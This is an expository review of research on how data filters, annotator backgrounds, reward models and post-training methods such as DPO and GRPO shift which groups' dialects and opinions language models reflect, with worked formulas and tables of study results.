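Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at the people a text mentions instead of its author. They found about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each of five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. They used a database of 10.8 million people to sort the mentions by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They then counted how many of the sentences naming each group would be removed by seven filters, four of which appear here.

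| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as trusted text | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as trusted text | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more of the sentences that name women, while both quality classifiers removed more of those that name men. Stranisci and Hardmeier stress the losses to women because they were studying filters as protection against harm, and the quality classifiers protected poorly. With OpenWebText as the trusted text, 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful survived, compared with 55% of all sentences. But removals change the make-up of a corpus whatever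 the reason for them, and the quality classifiers removed far more sentences. Women account for 20.6% of the mentions of Westerners in the unfiltered samples. By the study's figures, that share would fall to 20.3% after the word list but rise to 23.9% after the OpenWebText classifier.

The losses among women also look less alarming in detail. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, so at least part of the gap comes from text that developers meant to exclude. The study is also limited evidence about ordinary women, since it covered only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

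Word lists had a clearer effect on dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans use. Its highest share was 0.18% of documents, in a corpus that had undergone relatively little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only text that a classifier rated as educational, the share was 0.0009%. A comparison of C4 with and without its word list showed that the list removed 37% of the documents in African American Language but only about 8% of the corpus as a whole.

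The researchers also ran 16 automated filters on web pages in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as trusted text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is formal.

These counts depend on a program trained on Twitter posts to recognise the dialect, and it makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it had picked out and found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts with those features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect. So a developer who dropped the word list would recover some genuine writing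 and a fair amount of caricature.

### Pictures and their captions

Developers of image generators filter pairs of pictures and captions, commonly with an OpenAI model called CLIP. It converts the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the filter calculates how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

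Developers assume that pairs below a cutoff are mismatched and drop them. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this method on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a research dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They used the standard cutoff, which keeps the top 30% of pairs.

Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time. They made up about 36% of the pairs before filtering, so they would make up about 57% afterwards. CLIP learned from English captions, so this is unsurprising, but developers have used the same method to build collections they describe as multilingual. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity terms, and pictures from non-Western web domains passed less often than those from Western ones.

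Among pictures with a single detected face, there were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Among the young, however, girls passed the filter more often than boys. By race, faces that the researchers' method grouped as Black passed most often, and those it grouped as Asian passed least often. Software guessed all of these labels from the faces. Hong and colleagues also note that the differences may not be causal, because pictures of some groups may come from websites with better captions.

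### Why developers filter anyway

Filtering makes models cheaper to train and improves their scores on the tests that developers use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models trained on the best-scoring English text matched models trained on less selective data while using as little as a tenth of the tokens (words or parts of words). For a model of a given size, the computing cost is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and few companies would give up such a large saving to keep writing that the filters reject.

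Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, investigated why quality classifiers help. They trained small models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus and tested them on school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the selection became stricter, except when the trusted text was about mathematics and the selection became too specialised. With most of the trusted sources, however, the strictest selections made the models worse at predicting the trusted text. This suggests that the gains in accuracy did not come from training on text ever more like the trusted source.

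The explanation lies in what the classifier's score measures. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities say how typical the page is of the trusted text and of the crawl. A page can score well partly because it is unlike the bulk of the crawl, much of which is junk. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifiers help mainly by removing bad text. In one experiment, they treated a large filtered collection as the trusted text, filtered the web corpus again by that standard and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the result answered 53.8% of questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the collection.

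This is good news insofar as a filter can be useful without making a corpus resemble Wikipedia. If most of the benefit comes from removing junk, developers might also be able to use looser cutoffs, which would shrink the gaps between groups, as in the threshold example. But they have little incentive to do so as long as stricter cutoffs keep raising test scores. However, Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao in which very aggressive filtering with a GPT-3-style classifier made models worse at their tasks.

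These training experiments show that filters change models, but they measured test scores, not what the models treat as normal or endorse. The studies of school newspapers, websites, named people, dialect and captions measured what the filters removed, but did not train models on the remaining data.

Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. In the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, deleting documents lowered a model's accuracy on the facts they contained, which suggests that a filter that removes most pages about a subject will weaken the model's knowledge of it. Heavy filtering probably affects a model's defaults as well, since it changes the proportions that the model learns to reproduce. This is an inference from how training works, and none of these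 experiments tested it.

### English standards for other languages

Many languages have too little trusted text to train a quality classifier, so researchers have tried to borrow classifiers from languages that have more. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, used a multilingual model to convert pages into lists of numbers that are similar for similar meanings in different languages, then trained classifiers on those numbers. When a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected the French training text, the resulting language model had a higher average test score than when a French classifier selected it. In Chinese, average accuracy was 40.2% without quality filtering, 41.9% with a Chinese classifier and 42.4% with a classifier trained on many languages.

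The differences are small, and Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifiers learned something general about informative writing or only the formatting that Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer datasets share across languages.

Sabolčec and colleagues went further and applied English classifiers to other languages. They had a language model translate about five million web documents from 100 languages into English, and scored the translations with two popular English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original texts. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters, trained on the top-scoring 10% of text in each language, did about as well as models trained on text selected by existing multilingual filters. They also did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

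That last result is reassuring about facts, at least those in the tests. The method also avoids one of the problems with CLIP, because the researchers selected the top 10% within each language, so a language's low overall scores could not reduce its share of the corpus. But the pages kept in each language are those that would have scored well in English translation. A Gujarati page about a local custom has to meet a standard of educational value that developers designed for English web pages, and if it failed, a test of regional facts might not detect the loss.

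Keeping a fixed percentage of documents also affects small languages much more severely. Keeping only 10% would leave about 55 of the 546 Malawian documents in Chichewa that Al Ghussin and colleagues counted.

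## How annotators' backgrounds enter labels and reward models

The toxicity classifiers developers use to filter a corpus learn what counts as toxic from labelled examples. Reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training, learn similarly from annotators' choices. Typically, a few people judge each item, and the developer reduces their judgements to a single label that the model learns to imitate.

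### From several opinions to one label

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had people in eight world regions rate the offensiveness of a social media comment asking whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law an iota". The comment was rated offensive overall in North America, Latin America, the Arab world and the Indian cultural sphere, but inoffensive in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbours). A developer who hired annotators in only one region would record one of these labels, and the dataset would not show that other regions disagreed.

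Majority voting loses opinions even within a single pool of annotators. Suppose 70% of a pool find comments of this kind offensive and 30% don't, and five people drawn at random judge each comment. The chance that at least three of them hold the larger view is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The majority view becomes the label on about 84% of items, so a view held by 30% of the annotator pool appears in only about 16% of the labels. Assigning more annotators to each item lowers that share further.

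| Annotators per item | Labels that record the 70% view | Labels that record the 30% view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |

Developers pay for extra annotators because majority voting removes random mistakes, but it also removes consistent minority opinions. A skewed pool makes this worse. If people with the minority opinion make up 30% of the population but only 10% of the pool, they win fewer than 1% of five-person votes. Recording how annotators split on each item, instead of only the winning label, would preserve the minority opinion but still underrepresent it.

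Some disagreement is noise, though. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. Ambiguous texts and unclear instructions also divide people who share values. A 70/30 split on one comment doesn't by itself show that two groups see the world differently.

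### Who labels what

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues investigated which differences between annotators affect their labels. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, and five merely contained swearing.

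For the anti-Black posts, the best predictor was a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. It had a correlation of −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. Conservative politics had a correlation of −0.37. Race mattered much less. Black annotators gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and White annotators gave them 3.59. The result for beliefs is partly expected, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists is less likely to find such posts offensive. But a company that balances its annotators by race and never asks about their beliefs could still end up with a pool whose beliefs are heavily skewed.

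In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators rated those in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Such ratings may partly explain why toxicity detectors wrongly flag text in this dialect. In the first study, White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how they rated the dialect, though the researchers had expected them to.

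Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective API, a widely used commercial program that scores toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

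For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and had them rate 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men and women did not differ significantly. Black annotators also rated the same work emails as more polite than White annotators did, so they didn't simply judge everything more harshly.

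The original scores for these comments, which came from an earlier project, had a correlation of 0.66 with the average White rating but only about 0.4 with the average Black or Asian rating. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original annotators were probably White. The difference in correlations is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a representative American sample contains many more White people, so their average rating for each comment is less noisy, and less noisy averages tend to correlate better with other measures.

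The best-known international comparison, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), collected new labels from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries and compared them with the labels in existing datasets. One dataset covers the social acceptability of various actions. Christian volunteers, for example, rated going to church as good, while non-religious volunteers rated it as okay. That dataset's original labels had a correlation of 0.76 with those of volunteers from English-speaking countries, 0.54 with those from African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 with those from Latin America. GPT-4's answers showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.74, 0.47 and 0.47.

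But the English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings of the 300 statements, about 28 per statement, while Latin America supplied about one. Two other small groups also scored high, the Baltic countries at 0.73 with 140 ratings and the countries that Santy and colleagues class as Confucian at 0.75 with 528. Datasets and models may well lean towards Western annotators, but this ranking of regions is shaky.

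Davani and colleagues avoided the imbalance by recruiting 4,309 people from 21 countries, with at least 500 in each region. Each person rated 40 comments from a set of 4,554 in English. The researchers chose half of the comments because they were likely to divide opinion, and most of the others because they mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Agreement among people within a region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Sub-Saharan Africans agreed with each other 36% more than with people elsewhere, and North Americans 31% more, while people in the Sinosphere agreed with each other no more than with people elsewhere.

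Regions differ, but the differences within each region are far larger, which makes the comment about God's law weaker evidence of regional differences. A typical comment had only about four raters per region, so one person could often decide a region's label. Some comments would split the regions by chance alone, and Davani and colleagues picked this one out as one of the most divisive.

Annotators who share an identity with the people a text is about don't always agree either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of solidarity. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators each labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement on the same kind of scale was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the slur against women.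 Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers recruited them through organisations for AI researchers, so the figures are weak evidence about these communities as a whole. Still, if even such a narrow group disagrees this much, one Black or gay annotator's labels can't be treated as the community's view.

### How well does background predict a person's labels?

Several recent studies suggest that demographics have little effect on ratings once something is known about the individual annotator. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues combined five datasets with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an identification number for that person.

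For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no further improvement. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics barely helped. The researchers found that the gains from demographics in the first group came mostly from people with a unique combination of traits, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. In these cases the demographic description identified a single person, so the model had learned about that person rather than a group.

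*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that short written descriptions of a person's values, inferred from some of their ratings, contained more information about their other ratings than demographics did. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that beliefs matter more than race.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They combined more traits, including political ideology, and raised a standard accuracy score for predicting hate speech labels from 0.61 to 0.73. However, they split their data by text, not by person, so nearly everyone in the hate speech test had also supplied training data. With so many traits per person, their model could have used them to recognize individual annotators, and the study doesn't rule this out.

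Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tried to explain the conflicting results by dividing one hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographics helped most when the training examples were fairly clear-cut, the test examples were disputed, and the training set was large and included people similar to those in the test set. They measured how often a program ranks a text that an annotator called hateful or offensive above one that the annotator did not. With their best method, demographics raised this figure by 0.3 percentage points on one dataset and 4.2 on another. Simply giving an off-the-shelf model information about the annotator lowered it in five of six tests.

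The composition of the annotator pool still matters. Knowing an annotator's race only slightly improves a prediction of one rating, because annotators disagree so much for other reasons. But averaging ratings across a large pool largely cancels out individual quirks and preserves differences that a group shares. By Pei and Jurgens's figures, replacing an all-White pool with an all-Black one would raise the average offensiveness rating by about 0.29 points.

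Realistic changes would have smaller effects. If a pool were 87% White and 13% Black, removing every Black annotator would lower the average by about 0.04 points. The choice of annotators probably matters more when pools differ in politics or values, or when the text concerns a particular group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work where effects seemed strongest in such cases, for example when LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic comments.

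### How a reward model learns from choices

For an assistant, annotators usually compare two answers instead of rating one. A reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, $r(x,y)$, and developers commonly relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Only the gap between the scores, $d$, matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means the higher-scoring answer should win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of $-\ln P$ over the annotators' choices.

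Suppose 70% of annotators prefer telling the user who is struggling with a loss that healing takes time, while the rest prefer the reply that mentions faith. As with the white and red wedding dresses, the training loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the data, so the reward model scores the secular reply $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ higher. If the developer had five annotators vote on each of many such comparisons and recorded only the majority's choice, the secular reply would win 84% of them and the gap would nearly double, to 1.64.

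Pooling labels also hides which annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators are secular and choose the secular reply 88% of the time, while 30% are devout and choose the religious reply 88% of the time. A reward model trained only on the first group would score the secular reply 2 points higher than the religious one, and a model trained only on the second would score it 2 points lower. In the pooled data, annotators choose the secular reply 65% of the time, so a single reward model would score it 0.63 points higher.

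The resulting reward model averages the annotators' judgments into a mild secular preference that neither group holds. It would give the same scores if every annotator had been nearly indifferent. The model scores an answer from the prompt and the answer alone, without accounting for who is judging, so it applies the same secular preference to a devout user unless something in the prompt signals their faith. Even a mild preference matters once training starts to favour higher-scoring replies.

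### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from closest match to furthest was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well. They were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views.

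If the models had absorbed the opinions of technology workers or graduate students, one would expect a different profile. This profile may not be real, because a model with no clear preference spreads its percentages across the answers, which tends to make it look closest to whichever group is most divided. The test can't easily distinguish a reward model that favours less educated Southerners from one that has no clear preference on survey questions, which it was not built to handle. Two of the seven models, Starling and UltraRM, were also trained wholly or partly on GPT-4's judgements, so their leanings don't come only from human annotators.

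Elle also tried telling the models whom to represent, for example by asking them to answer as a woman would. This had little effect, and in most cases the match was better without the instruction. On questions about stereotypes, some models preferred the stereotyped answer and others avoided it. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and the models were small enough for a university to run.

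### What developers disclose

Researchers can't link a reward model's leanings to its annotators without knowing who the annotators were, and developers often don't report this. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review of 63 datasets for detecting offensive language, of which only 12 came with detailed information about the annotators.

OpenAI was more open than most in 2022, when it described the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, a less Western group than critics of such data often describe. But OpenAI had selected its contractors partly by how well their labels agreed with those of its own researchers. Selecting people this way can make the labels of someone in Manila similar to those of someone in San Francisco, which readers could not tell from a list of nationalities.

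Academic teams also shape their annotator pools. Sap and colleagues note that some creators of hate speech datasets chose crowdworkers for their liberal views, and that many others gave annotators a detailed definition to follow. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but the labels then partly reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the definition. A useful disclosure would therefore include the instructions and the selection test as well as the annotators' demographics.

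### When models do the labelling

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators because they are fast and cheap. Asking the same model five times adds little diversity, because its answers mostly reflect the same leanings. By contrast, five people drawn from a divided pool will sometimes produce a majority for the view that fewer people in the pool hold.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) investigated whose judgements such models reproduce. They had 23 open-weight models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Americans of known backgrounds had already rated the same texts. The researchers then scored how closely the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings matched the spread of ratings in each group, with 1 being a perfect match.

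Without any demographic instructions, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. The gap between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 for models straight from pretraining and 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions. The models were equally close to men and women. Because there were more White annotators, Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with matched numbers. The gaps shrank, but the groups ranked in the same order for the instruction-tuned models and most of the others. The matched comparison makes this finding more convincing than the earlier correlations with unequal groups. The finding also differs from Elle's finding that reward models were closest to less educated people, so the group a model resembles seems to depend on the task and the method of comparison.

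One simple way to try to diversify labels is to tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group. For models straight from pretraining, this improved the match between the model's labels and those of nearly every group. For instruction-tuned models, which developers would normally use, it improved the match with White annotators but worsened it with Black, Asian and female annotators. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer "as a Black annotator" lowered the match with real Black annotators by 0.074.

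The models' ratings seem to reflect stereotypes. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but the instruction to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models from the Llama and Qwen families with the annotators that Davani and colleagues had recruited. They described each model by the cases in which its label matched no human label, and identified the quarter of the annotators it most resembled. If background made no difference, 25% of every group would fall into that quarter. When the descriptions came from three other datasets, the quarter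 included about 22% of sub-Saharan African men aged 18 to 30 and 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the text that all four models learned from. The figures were almost identical for every model, which might indicate a common cause but could also result from reducing each model and each person to three numbers. When the descriptions came from Davani and colleagues' own comments, the pattern varied by model, and one of the Llama models resembled young sub-Saharan African men slightly more often than expected by chance.

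## How post-training sets a model's values and enlarges majorities

When annotators split 60 to 40 between two answers, the reward model learns only a mild preference, but an assistant trained on its scores may give the majority's answer 98% of the time. The size of this increase depends on the training method, especially one of its settings, and on the starting model.

### From a 60% majority to 98% of answers

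Suppose developers trained an assistant only to earn the highest possible score from its reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that even a 51% majority would then win every time, because its preferred answer scores slightly higher. Such an assistant also tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The standard objective is

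$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

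*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the ideal solution. For a single prompt, add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

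The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on annotators' choices without a separate reward model, has the same ideal solution.

If 60% of annotators prefer the secular reply to the religious one for the user who is struggling with a loss, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If these are the only two possible replies, training multiplies the starting odds of the secular reply by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With even starting odds and $\beta = 1$, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the assistant gives the secular reply 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant gives the secular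 reply 98% of the time.

| Share of secular replies before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

When the model starts out giving each answer equal probability, $\beta$ works much like the temperature setting in the wedding-dress example. But anyone running the model can turn the temperature back up, whereas $\beta$ takes effect during training, which changes the model itself.

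The assistant reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is evenly divided. Even splits in the starting model seem to be rare. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a Llama 2 model, its relative preference for one answer over the other was usually close to 0% or 100%, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

Researchers explain the distortion differently. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, which carries the starting model's leanings into the trained one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as a way to offset this that developers must tune carefully. The table shows both effects. At $\beta = 1$, the starting model causes all of the mismatch, and as $\beta$ falls, the reward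 becomes the main cause. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal solution exactly, in which case a small $\beta$ can push it towards very few answers.

The 98% figure assumes that the reward model learned the 60/40 split exactly and that training ran until it reached the ideal solution, though developers often stop earlier. It also depends on the scale of the rewards relative to $\beta$, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Real replies also differ in length, tone and usefulness, and annotators' preferences about those could easily outweigh a gap of 0.41. The example shows how a modest majority could become near-unanimous, but finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

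### How early supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values

To find out where a model's values come from, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured them repeatedly during post-training in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned each of four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers.

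At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They based the questions on prompts from people in 75 countries. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

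The values changed early in training. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Of the relevant examples the researchers sampled, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and may not realise they are also choosing a stance on immigration.

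Bhatia and colleagues continued training with two standard collections of preference data, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses a reward model and the penalty described above, and with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that does not keep the model close to its starting version. They report minimal changes in values, which fits the results for abortion and immigration, where training on UltraFeedback moved no stance by more than 0.18. On climate change, however, the same data raised support by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than the Alpaca effect on immigration that the paper treats as important.

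They argue that the changes are mostly small because the chosen and rejected answers in these collections usually express similar values. The pairs differ mainly in length, tone or style, so an annotator who picks the better answer reveals little about their views on immigration or abortion.

To test this, the researchers had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. Training on the first version raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 with DPO and by 0.15 with SimPO. On the second version, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because supervised fine-tuning had left it with few opposing answers to build on.

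PPO hardly moved the model in either direction. Since the labels all favored the same direction, the formula would predict a large change unless $\beta$ was high, and Bhatia and colleagues did find larger changes when they lowered $\beta$. With DPO, however, lowering $\beta$ made the changes smaller. The formula describes where training would eventually end, so it can be inaccurate for a run that stops well before then.

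These models are small by current standards, but there is some sign that the pattern extends to larger ones. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others reporting that supervised fine-tuning drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studied the effect of DPO on values, and the researchers worried that supervised fine-tuning would shift those values first. So they took 50,000 examples from a public dataset, had a model flag any that were relevant to at least one of 66 values, and fine-tuned on 19,748 of the rest.

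### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly measured *amplification*, which is how much more a model's answers favour the majority view than its training data does. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair they built 11 training corpora, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

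The researchers trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. Some paths added direct preference optimisation (DPO), and some added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus so that the final stage would start from a roughly neutral model.

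Let $p$ be the first group's share of the corpus, and let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's most common answer. The agreement score is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and the amplification score is

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

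After supervised fine-tuning on a corpus with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 had an agreement score of 0.72, so it amplified the majority by 12 points. The score was 0.75 when DPO was the final training stage and 0.70 when GRPO was.

The table shows the published amplification scores averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points, which a model would reach if it chose the majority's answer to every question. The middle column covers questions that appeared in the model's training data in other wordings.

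| Training path | Amplification on trained questions | Amplification on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 16.5 points | −6.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |

On the trained questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and group pair showed amplification. The amplification persisted when the researchers changed the random seed, started from models that could already follow instructions, or mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions.

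On new questions, the models still leaned towards the group that dominated the corpus, but less strongly than the corpus did. These results may be closer to ordinary use, because users ask about far more topics than any developer can cover. They suggest that a skewed set of opinions spreads more weakly to other subjects, and that strong amplification is mainly a risk on issues the training data addresses directly.

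Part of the amplification comes from the way the study counts answers. It records only the model's most probable option, so a model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would have an agreement score of 100%. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path but did not disappear. It shrank most for supervised fine-tuning alone, so the ranking of the paths depends on the measure.

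The results also match the formula only loosely. DPO used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which in the ideal case turns a 60% majority into 98% and would make the majority's answer the top choice on every question, but the measured agreement was 75%. Training may have stopped early, or the 60/40 split may have varied between questions. GRPO had no penalty, so a full run should have ended in unanimity, yet it amplified the majority less than DPO.

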